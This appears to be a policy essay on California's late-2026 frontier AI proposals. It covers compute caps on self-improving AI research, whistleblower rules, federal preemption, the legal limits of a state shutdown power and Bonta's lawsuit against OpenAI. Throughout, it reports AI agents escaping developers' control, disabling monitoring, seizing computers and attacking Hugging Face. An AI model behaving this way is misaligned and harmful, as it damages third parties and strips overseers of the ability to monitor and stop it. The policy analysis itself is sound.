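The bill would limit the share of computing power that companies can devote to RSI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported that the bill targets the five fastest-moving developers and that Cal OES would adjust the caps every quarter. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, written for the privacy association IAPP, reported that Cal OES could also restrict the deployment of frontier models and make companies do more research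 into the models' risks.

A cap on the share of chips used for automated research is simple, but it would let a company do more of that research just by buying chips for other purposes. A company with a million chips and a 10% cap could use 100,000 for automated research. If it bought another 500,000 to serve customers, it could use 150,000, although nothing would have become safer. A competitor with 200,000 chips could use only 20,000. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, reported that an OpenAI employee known as Roon had mixed feelings about it because of these caps.

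An absolute limit would avoid that problem but would go out of date as researchers learned to do more with each chip. Mowshowitz wrote that the bill also includes a delay before companies can use a new model for AI research. A delay seems easier to enforce than a limit set as a share, since an auditor only has to check when the model started doing that research. It also gives evaluators time to examine the model before it helps build another.

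A cap could also slow safety research, which uses AI for many of the same tasks. SB 27 would count risk mitigation separately, but that would give companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety work. Some research is both, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer and more profitable.

Disclosure should come first because the state can require it before anyone has settled these questions, and a few months of reports would show what a sensible cap might be. But lawmakers should create the power to set a cap when they require disclosure. If Mowshowitz is right about the timing, waiting for the reports before starting to write a law could be too late.

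### Protection for contractors and former employees

A company could hide automated research from the state more easily than from its own workers. GovOps recommended extending SB 53's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, according to Lost Coast Outpost. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who qualified for protection and weakening the safeguards.

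The contractor Irregular built the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations, so its staff might have been the first to spot the open internet connection. Former employees need protection because a company can still sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement or threaten to take away their shares. In 2024, OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could lose vested equity if they criticised the company.

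"Illusion" is a little harsh, since other California law already protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. But when the conduct is dangerous but legal, SB 53 protects only people whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster and notices a model training its successor at night probably doesn't qualify. Adding contractors and former staff wouldn't help that engineer, so lawmakers should also drop the job requirement.

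Lawmakers will also have to change two definitions of a critical safety incident, because SB 53 has one for companies' reports and another for whistleblowers. If they widened only the first, a company might have to report an escape even though its own safety staff had no special protection for warning about it.

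## Washington, state power and the 2028 presidential race

Congress could override any of the November proposals that California's lawmakers enact. Frontier models and the agents that misbehave both operate across state lines, so a national law would be the natural way to regulate them. California acted because there wasn't one. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October 2026 guide to the dispute, noted that Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law and that states had written their own.

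States don't need federal permission to regulate frontier AI, because the US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states, including the general power to protect health and safety. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) lists Colorado, Connecticut and Utah among the other states with some rules on AI transparency or safety.

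Opponents of state AI laws mostly complain that companies will face a patchwork of different rules. This objection is weak against incident reports, since a company can send much the same report to several states, but much stronger against the shutdown power. If all 50 states could switch off a model everywhere, the most easily alarmed governor would decide for the whole country, and people in other states couldn't vote that governor out.

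### The attempts to stop state AI laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's tax and spending package, the "big, beautiful bill", which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The Senate was still considering the bill in June, when Newsom's expert group published its report on frontier AI. According to GovTech, a news site about technology in state and local government, the experts argued that good state laws could protect consumers and keep open "critical pathways for federal action".

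On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Even Republicans who disliked California's approach saw a problem with blocking state rules when Congress had none of its own. If the ban had survived, SB 53 would probably have been unenforceable from the day Newsom signed it.

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were looking for another bill that could carry a similar ban. They considered the annual defence bill but could not get the ban into it. Instead, on 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal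 law that would override many state rules.

Newsom replied the same day that Trump and David Sacks, his AI adviser, were "running a con". His office argued in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* that leaving AI to Trump and congressional Republicans would in practice mean no safeguards. The Senate had taken a similar position when it voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

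Trump's order asked his advisers to leave some subjects to the states, including how state governments buy AI. Newsom used that freedom in his March 2026 order on purchasing (Governor of California, 2026). He also let the state's chief information security officer check whether federal procurement changes "improperly restrict procurement" and recommend a response.

### What Congress proposed in 2026

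The 2026 proposals offered the states' defenders more than the 2025 ban had, because they included some federal rules. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have combined outside audits of the big developers with a three-year suspension of state laws. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

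The suspension covered state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). So a state law on how employers use AI to screen job applicants might survive, but California's SB 53 and nearly everything GovOps proposed in November concern how companies build, test and contain their models.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer groups opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The proposed three-year preemption is also long for this field, given that GPT-4 was three months old three years before the draft came out.

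In September a group of senators worked on a stronger bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. This would be a reasonable trade if the federal power were real and officials used it, but California would be worse off if it lost its own laws and the federal regulator never blocked anything.

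Other members of Congress wanted a federal kill switch, and Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, described two bills that would require one. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require the most powerful developers to be able to suspend or shut down their systems. It would let the secretaries of homeland security and commerce and the director of national intelligence step in when a system was causing harm. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wrote the AI Emergency Button Act, which would also require a shutdown capability, but the Senate blocked it in September.

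Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thought the discussion showed "how nontechnical various people are". He told NBC News that AI systems could not yet seize computers by themselves and resist being shut down, and he preferred mandatory monitoring. He is right that better monitoring would have helped more in July. But OpenAI's agents did seize computers, including part of OpenAI's own network, so only his claim about resisting shutdown still seems right.

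By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted to pass his before the new Congress arrives in January.

### Trump's answer to the calls for a slowdown

Trump first responded to the slowdown calls on 13 September, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). In his view, whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

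Trump was angrier the next day. In social media posts collected in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He also argued that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, agreed that people were too alarmed.

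A country that slows down alone may lose its lead to China, whose developers would not have to obey a Californian auditor. That is a good reason to be careful about caps on AI research, but a weak objection to a 48-hour incident report, which delays a company by only an afternoon. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has more to lose from Chinese competition than most people, wrote that no competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

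Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. It was a fair question. AI leaders may expect the rules to hurt smaller competitors more, or they may be frightened. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the same people were describing failures at their own companies.

One fact supported Trump's claim to be a sufficient guardrail: his administration had stopped foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June. He boasted of having kept the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. So he objects to rules about when the government should shut off a model, not to the shutoff itself. A president who decides case by case can move quickly, but nobody can predict what he will do, and his successor may do the opposite.

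These posts came four days before Newsom signed his order. By early December, Trump had made no direct public reply to the order or the November report. The Justice Department had little to sue over because recommendations are not legally binding.

### Can Washington override California?

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can write preemption into a statute, as the 2026 drafts would have done. Courts can also infer it when a company can't obey both laws at once, when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or when Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for state law.

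All of these need a federal law, and a president can't create one by executive order. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas set aside its own court rules to carry out an international judgment, because Congress had not given him that power. Trump's December order can lead to lawsuits and put pressure on a state's budget, but it does not cancel SB 53.

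Federal agencies have more room to override state law, but it is limited. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let California enforce its net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favouring some websites over others. The Federal Communications Commission had given up its own power to impose such rules, so it could not stop California from imposing them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has fought every federal preemption move since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. That is mostly right under current law, but it would no longer be right if Congress gave an agency authority over frontier models.

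Nuclear power offers a precedent for how Congress could limit California's authority over AI. In 1983 the Supreme Court let the state block new nuclear plants, but only because its reasons were economic. Congress had reserved nuclear safety for the federal government, so the state could not have blocked the plants on safety grounds. If Congress treated frontier AI the same way, California could still regulate prices, jobs and electricity, but could not impose the safety rules that GovOps proposed.

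A shutdown order could also run into legal trouble if federal agencies were using the model. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled against California's ban on private immigration detention centres because the ban would have given the state control over a federal operation. A California order that switched off software the military relied on would invite the same objection. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by exempting copies that run only for the federal government, but that would leave control of those copies to federal officials.

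### Users in other states

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have long held that it also stops states from burdening that trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. A California shutdown order is an obvious target for a challenge under this rule because it would cut off customers in the other 49 states.

California won the most important recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court let the state ban the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens, although nearly all the pork came from farms outside California. It rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects beyond their borders.

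But Californians were buying that pork in California. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit struck down part of a California law that made sellers pay artists a royalty when their work was resold, because it applied to sales made wholly in other states. The pork decision may have weakened that precedent, but an AI company would cite it if California officials tried to stop a model in a Texas data centre from answering people in Ohio.

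An order that only stopped the company from serving Californians would be the safest legally, but it would be nearly useless against an AI agent, which can attack a Los Angeles hospital from Texas. A better approach is to limit the power to models that threaten people or property in California. The state would then have a local reason for an order that affects other states, and courts weigh the local benefit against the burden on those states. Short-lived orders should do better in that comparison than long ones.

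### Free speech and due process

An AI company could argue that a shutdown order silences speech. Federal appeals courts have treated computer code as a form of expression, but the law on AI output is unsettled. In May 2025, in a case about a teenager's suicide, a trial judge in Florida declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

Even if a model's output is speech, the government can sometimes close a service for reasons unrelated to the opinions it expresses. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices relied partly on Congress's judgment about national security, and a state could not expect the same deference. California would have a good case for shutting down a model that was breaking into computers, but a weaker one if officials acted because they disliked what the model told people.

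Reporting requirements can raise free-speech problems. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of two California laws that made internet companies report on harmful content. One required them to assess how their products might expose children to it, and the other to explain their policies on subjects such as hate speech. The judges thought the state was forcing companies to give opinions on controversial matters. A requirement to report that an AI agent had escaped should survive because it concerns a fact. Requiring companies to publish assessments of how dangerous a model might become is more open to challenge, though the danger of a cyberattack is less a matter of opinion than the danger of an offensive post.

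The due-process claim is weaker if the law sets a clear trigger and the state holds a prompt hearing after it acts, as with dangerous coal mines. Saxena (2026) reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the power would apply when a system poses an imminent danger and its developer "cannot or will not contain it". This wording would cover a company that tries to stop its model and fails, a case the first news reports had left unclear.

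Newsweek added that the November report describes several layers of intervention rather than a single switch. This should also help in court, since a judge is more likely to accept a shutdown if officials had milder options and could explain why they were not enough. A company might also demand compensation for its losses. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment, so a shutdown of a few days probably wouldn't automatically entitle a company to payment either.

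These arguments all rely on analogy, since no court is known to have ruled on a state's power to shut down an AI model. No court can rule on California's until the Legislature creates that power. Addicting Info treats a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case for state regulation, but the case may settle little about emergencies. Colorado's lawmakers wrote that law mainly to stop AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending.

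### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January. According to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), the party plans to introduce many bills on AI and data centres, whereas the Republican Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it.

It is less clear whether voters asked for this. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Giella that voters had rejected "Big Tech", and cited his group's own poll, in which 81% wanted candidates who support AI safety. That is weak evidence, because almost anyone would tell a pollster they support safety. In the Lawfare article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) wrote that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress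 could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Trump still has to sign any bill, and before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so it would need many Republican votes. Some would be available, since Moran and Kennedy both put their names to kill switch bills, but Republicans would find it harder to override their own party's president than to vote for a bill in the first place.

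The midterms therefore make a simple ban on state AI laws much less likely, but they don't remove the threat to California. Trump will probably want something in return for signing any AI bill, and he has wanted to override state laws since 2025. Some Democrats may agree to that in exchange for a strong enough federal law, as Trahan was willing to do for a three-year period.

Newsom instead wants California's framework to serve as what Newsroom America calls "a floor, not a ceiling" for national rules. The federal minimum wage is a floor of this kind, since every state must respect it but can set a higher one, as California does. This arrangement would suit California very well but offer the companies much less, because they mainly want a federal law to create one set of rules, and a floor lets every state add to them. A compromise might set uniform national testing standards and let states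 demand incident reports and act in emergencies.

### Ambition or changed evidence?

Newsom is widely expected to run for president in 2028. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026), published the day he signed the September order, called him a "presumptive presidential candidate" and noted that other politicians with national ambitions, such as Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, had also taken up AI safety. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (The Big Picture and Beeton, 2026) described AI as a threshold issue for the race.

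The affair can easily be read as campaigning. The November press release carried a Sacramento dateline, but Newsom promoted the report in Washington, although California legislators would decide on any state bill. He used the announcement to attack Trump for "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse", and his office put the kill switch in its headlines. On 23 November, Saxena reported, Newsom said his administration had already drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. That would have let him sign it himself rather than leave it to his successor.

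The other reading is that Newsom changed his mind because the facts changed. When he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked for evidence about what AI systems could do, and he got it in the summer of 2026. He had already signed SB 53 in 2025, when there was less alarm to exploit. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no electoral motive, also moved towards outside auditors and shutdown rules after the incidents. And a politician interested only in headlines would not have bothered with whistleblower protections for contractors.

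Newsom has gone back and forth on regulating AI. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, he vetoed a bill to restrict companion chatbots for children and another to limit employers' use of AI in disciplining and firing workers. His office has boasted of partnerships with Nvidia, Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft. Yet in September 2026 he signed dozens of bills, some of them to protect children, workers and people who live near data centres from AI and its effects, according to Lost Coast Outpost. He would presumably say that these positions are consistent. *Gavin Newsom Wants an Emergency Brake on AI. Here's His Plan* (McCormick, 2026) reports that in December he was arguing that rules create trust.

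Newsom's presidential ambitions explain the publicity better than they explain the proposals. The wider incident reports and independent checks respond to specific failures from the summer, and a governor with no plans to run for president might well have asked for them. The timing of the Washington trip and Newsom's fondness for the phrase "kill switch" look like campaigning.

Newsom's motives may affect how hard he keeps pushing for the proposals, though they don't change the proposals' merits. A presidential campaign needs money, and AI companies and their investors have plenty. On 2 December, Common Dreams' *‘Newsom 2028 Is Now Open for Business!’* (2026) reported that he might welcome back technology executives who had supported Trump and give AI leaders a role in shaping the rules. His critics took this as an offer to sell influence. It could also be ordinary coalition-building, but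 Newsom will find it harder to insist on the expensive parts of his plan if he is asking the same people for donations.

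## After the report: responses and the path to legislation

On 19 November, the day after releasing the November report, Newsom published a page of endorsements from AI safety groups, a lawyer, an OpenAI employee and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. The page is more useful for identifying who will side with Newsom and what they want than for judging how hard the fight in the Legislature will be, because nobody on it objects to anything important.

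### The report's supporters

Charlie Bullock's opinion probably deserves the most weight, because he works for LawAI, a legal research group that doesn't sell audits. He called the report "excellent" and noted that it leaves the Legislature to decide who pays the auditors and who selects them, which he took as "an encouraging sign". That is at least honest, but those two decisions largely determine whether an audit is useful, and lobbyists who can't stop the audits will try to use them to weaken the audits.

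AVERI and Fathom have a more direct interest. AVERI exists to make outside audits of frontier AI universal. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, expected to qualify as a verifier itself. Fathom's Andrew Freedman read the report as a "full-throated endorsement of IVOs" and congratulated Gillian Hadfield, the adviser whose work on regulatory markets is the basis for IVOs. He also came closest of anyone on the page to admitting difficulties, predicting disagreements over "logistics, timing, and costs" and over the powers of the states and the federal government.

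AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, though these give him little authority over companies beyond the state's own purchasing.

Jay Shooster, who runs the safety group Citizen Safe AI, thought Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" by getting the recommendations into law. Newsroom America quoted Rob Reich, one of the four advisers, as saying that the sandwiches in a frontier developer's cafeteria get more oversight than its models. This is true of inspections, because a county health inspector can enter the cafeteria unannounced, while no state official has a similar right to enter the laboratory.

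### The companies and their employees

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, responded for the company. He had helped lead Newsom's 2025 expert group before joining Anthropic. According to Lost Coast Outpost, he said Anthropic was encouraged to see the report move the conversation forward on issues like independent evaluation. This fits what Anthropic asked for in October, but "encouraged" is cautious. Anthropic will find it harder to support a cap on automated AI research, which would limit its own work, or a shutdown order that an official can issue without a judge.

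Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, strongly supported many of the report's ideas and promised to advocate for them. When the first bills appeared in December, Mowshowitz collected similar remarks from Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, and from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Nanda hoped Google would support the bills, which suggests it had not yet done so.

These employees know the technology and would have to work under the rules, so their support is some evidence that the rules are workable. It is weak evidence of what their employers will do. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, though most of the big companies opposed it.

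### The likely opponents

The trade groups that opposed the auditor laws in August have more reason to oppose these proposals, which include compulsory audits. The Business Software Alliance can repeat its argument that AI auditing is too immature. The Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed even a public registry of auditors.

Mowshowitz expects complaints of regulatory capture, meaning that big companies are using the rules to keep out small ones. He replies that the important restrictions would apply only to frontier developers, putting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. He is mostly right, but a test based on research spending would also cover a well-funded newcomer with no customers, which would feel the cost of compliance more than Google.

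The emergency powers also face a civil liberties objection. AB 1, the bill Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in December, would let Cal OES order a company to disclose information about an incident. The most relevant information may be what users typed, which can include details about their illnesses, marriages and crimes.

In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because the hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. Officials can act faster in an emergency, but once the immediate danger has passed, a law on AI incidents should require the state to get a judge's approval before reading users' conversations.

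### From a recommendation to a binding rule

None of the proposals will bind a company until a legislator introduces a bill, both houses pass the same text, and the governor signs it or lets it become law without a signature. The bill must get through committees in each house, including an appropriations committee if it would cost the state much money. AB 1405, the registry law, was stuck in an appropriations committee for almost a year. An ordinary bill then needs 41 of the 80 votes in the Assembly and 21 of the 40 in the Senate. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but California's Legislature has not done so in more than 40 years.

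Some of the proposals would then need regulations. A law on minimum safety standards, for example, would probably leave the details to an agency. The agency would normally have to publish a draft, accept comments for at least 45 days and get approval from the state's Office of Administrative Law. Lawmakers can authorise emergency regulations, which take effect sooner but expire unless the agency completes the normal process.

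The new Legislature met on 7 December, and White reported that its session would start in earnest on 4 January 2027. Becerra takes office the same day. In November, Newsom had asked for legislation within 30 days, but the state constitution bars committees from hearing a regular-session bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the house agree to waive the wait. Without a waiver, a bill introduced on 7 December could not be heard until 7 January, after Newsom leaves office. The rule does not apply in a special session, which helps explain why he wanted one, but he had not called one by 8 December.

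Becerra and the Legislature can choose among four routes.

| Route | Votes needed in each house | When the law takes effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | Majority | 1 January 2028, if it passes in 2027 | Slow |
| Urgency bill | Two-thirds | When the governor signs it | It may not create an office or change an office's duties |
| Bill attached to the state budget | Majority | When the governor signs it, usually in summer | It must relate to the budget, and the public gets little time to debate it |
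| Special-session bill | Majority | The 91st day after the session ends | The governor must call the session |

An urgency bill is realistic, since SB 53 and SB 813 both passed with more than two-thirds of each house. But AB 1 would give Cal OES new powers and includes a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, so opponents could argue that it does not qualify as an urgency bill. Lawmakers could avoid this objection by putting the incident-reporting provisions in an urgency bill and the rest in an ordinary one.

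Becerra called the report a starting point and promised to move quickly with the Legislature to enact "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority". He set no deadline, saying only that change "begins" in January. He did not mention a cap on recursive self-improvement (RSI), the most disputed recommendation.

His first budget proposal, due by 10 January, will be an early test. Cal OES can't use a shutdown power well without money to pay engineers who can judge an AI incident at any hour.

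### The bills of 7 December

Legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the first day of the session, according to Focal News. AB 1 is the closest to the report and probably has the best chance. Mowshowitz reported that Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author, which helps because the Speaker appoints the Assembly's committees. The state Department of Justice under Attorney General Rob Bonta co-sponsors the bill, as do the Secure AI Project and Encode. (In California, a bill's sponsor is an organisation that promotes it and often helps write it.)

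AB 1 would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, half the time GovOps recommended, and within one hour if lives are at imminent risk, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The shorter deadline matters less than the bill's wider definition of an incident, which would cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents. After OpenAI's June alarm, a report would have been due on 28 June under AB 1 and on 29 June under the GovOps recommendation, both well before the attack on Hugging Face. The one-hour deadline is sensible only if a phone call is enough, because the company's engineers should spend that hour stopping the model.

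The bill would also require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, not just before releasing it. This requirement would cover research models like the one behind most of the trouble in July. Cal OES would be able to issue emergency orders.

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 is more ambitious. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* described its purpose as setting "speed limits" for AI. The bill would cap the computing power companies use for automated research and require them to spend a minimum amount on safety and security. Mowshowitz reported that it could also lead to absolute limits on how fast models' capabilities advance.

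Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, appeared with Becker and Bonta to support the bill. He said companies skip basic safety practices because they have no time and fear falling behind. This is a good argument for imposing the same rules on all of them at once, though California can't bind a competitor in China that does no business in the state.

Mowshowitz reported that a third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. This is probably the "temporary moratorium" on self-improving AI that KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) mentions. SB 11 may have little chance of passing, but it could help SB 27 by making Becker's caps look moderate.

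Another proposal would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, Focal News reported. This could backfire, because a manager who might go to prison over an escape has a strong reason not to look for one, and the state would then hear about fewer incidents. A better law would make it a crime to hide an escape from the state.

### Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, two days before the report came out, Bonta used existing law to sue the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that he had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September.

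The suit has two legal bases, neither written for AI. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. He also calls the company a public nuisance, which means something that interferes with rights a whole community shares, such as a factory polluting a river. He argues that OpenAI put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

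The deception claim looks stronger. According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 test incidents in which agents escaped its control, but had told the public about only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and staying silent is not always deceptive, so Bonta will have to show that OpenAI's public statements gave a false impression. Even so, if the figures are right, the state needed a subpoena to learn of more than 50 incidents, which is the best evidence so far for requiring companies to report them.

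The nuisance claim is riskier. In 2017, a California appeal court upheld an order for three companies to pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of such products. Bonta also has to persuade the court that the danger continues, which was easier to show in the California case because the paint was still on the walls.

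Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. The warnings that OpenAI's staff misjudged in May and June support his view.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to the public. In 2022, a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

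The court order could matter more than the money. A judge or a settlement might require OpenAI to monitor its tests and let outsiders check them. That would give California part of what GovOps recommended, but only for one company.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company wanted "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". His objection is a good argument for an industry-wide law, but it does little to answer the charge that OpenAI misled people.

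Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's published disclosures against it, including its admission that agents had disabled monitoring. Other companies may decide to publish less as a result. A reporting law would reduce that temptation by making it illegal to stay silent.

### Lawsuits after harm and rules beforehand

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison between lawsuits and safety rules in 1984. Lawsuits work well when companies know more about the risks than officials do, since a company that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it. Relying on lawsuits also costs little when nothing goes wrong. Rules work better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or might escape being sued.

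AI companies know more than officials, which is a reason to rely on lawsuits. But a model that helped somebody start an epidemic could do far more damage than any company could pay for, and the victims might never learn which model was involved. Hugging Face, for example, did not know for several days in July whose agents had attacked it.

Lawsuits also deal badly with near misses. Hugging Face said the agents got into five customer datasets, which would probably support only a modest claim for damages. With the same precautions from OpenAI, the agents could have done much more harm in a hospital's network. An inspector can object to weak precautions without waiting for the injury that a suit for damages requires.

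Lawsuits can also be slow. Santa Clara County began the lead paint case in 2000, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. OpenAI might release many generations of models in that time. The state can ask for a temporary order while a case continues, but it would have to persuade a judge separately for each company.

California therefore needs the rules, but it should keep allowing lawsuits over dangers the rules don't cover. Companies will probably ask for protection from liability in return for accepting audits, as the first version of SB 813 offered, and legislators should refuse again.
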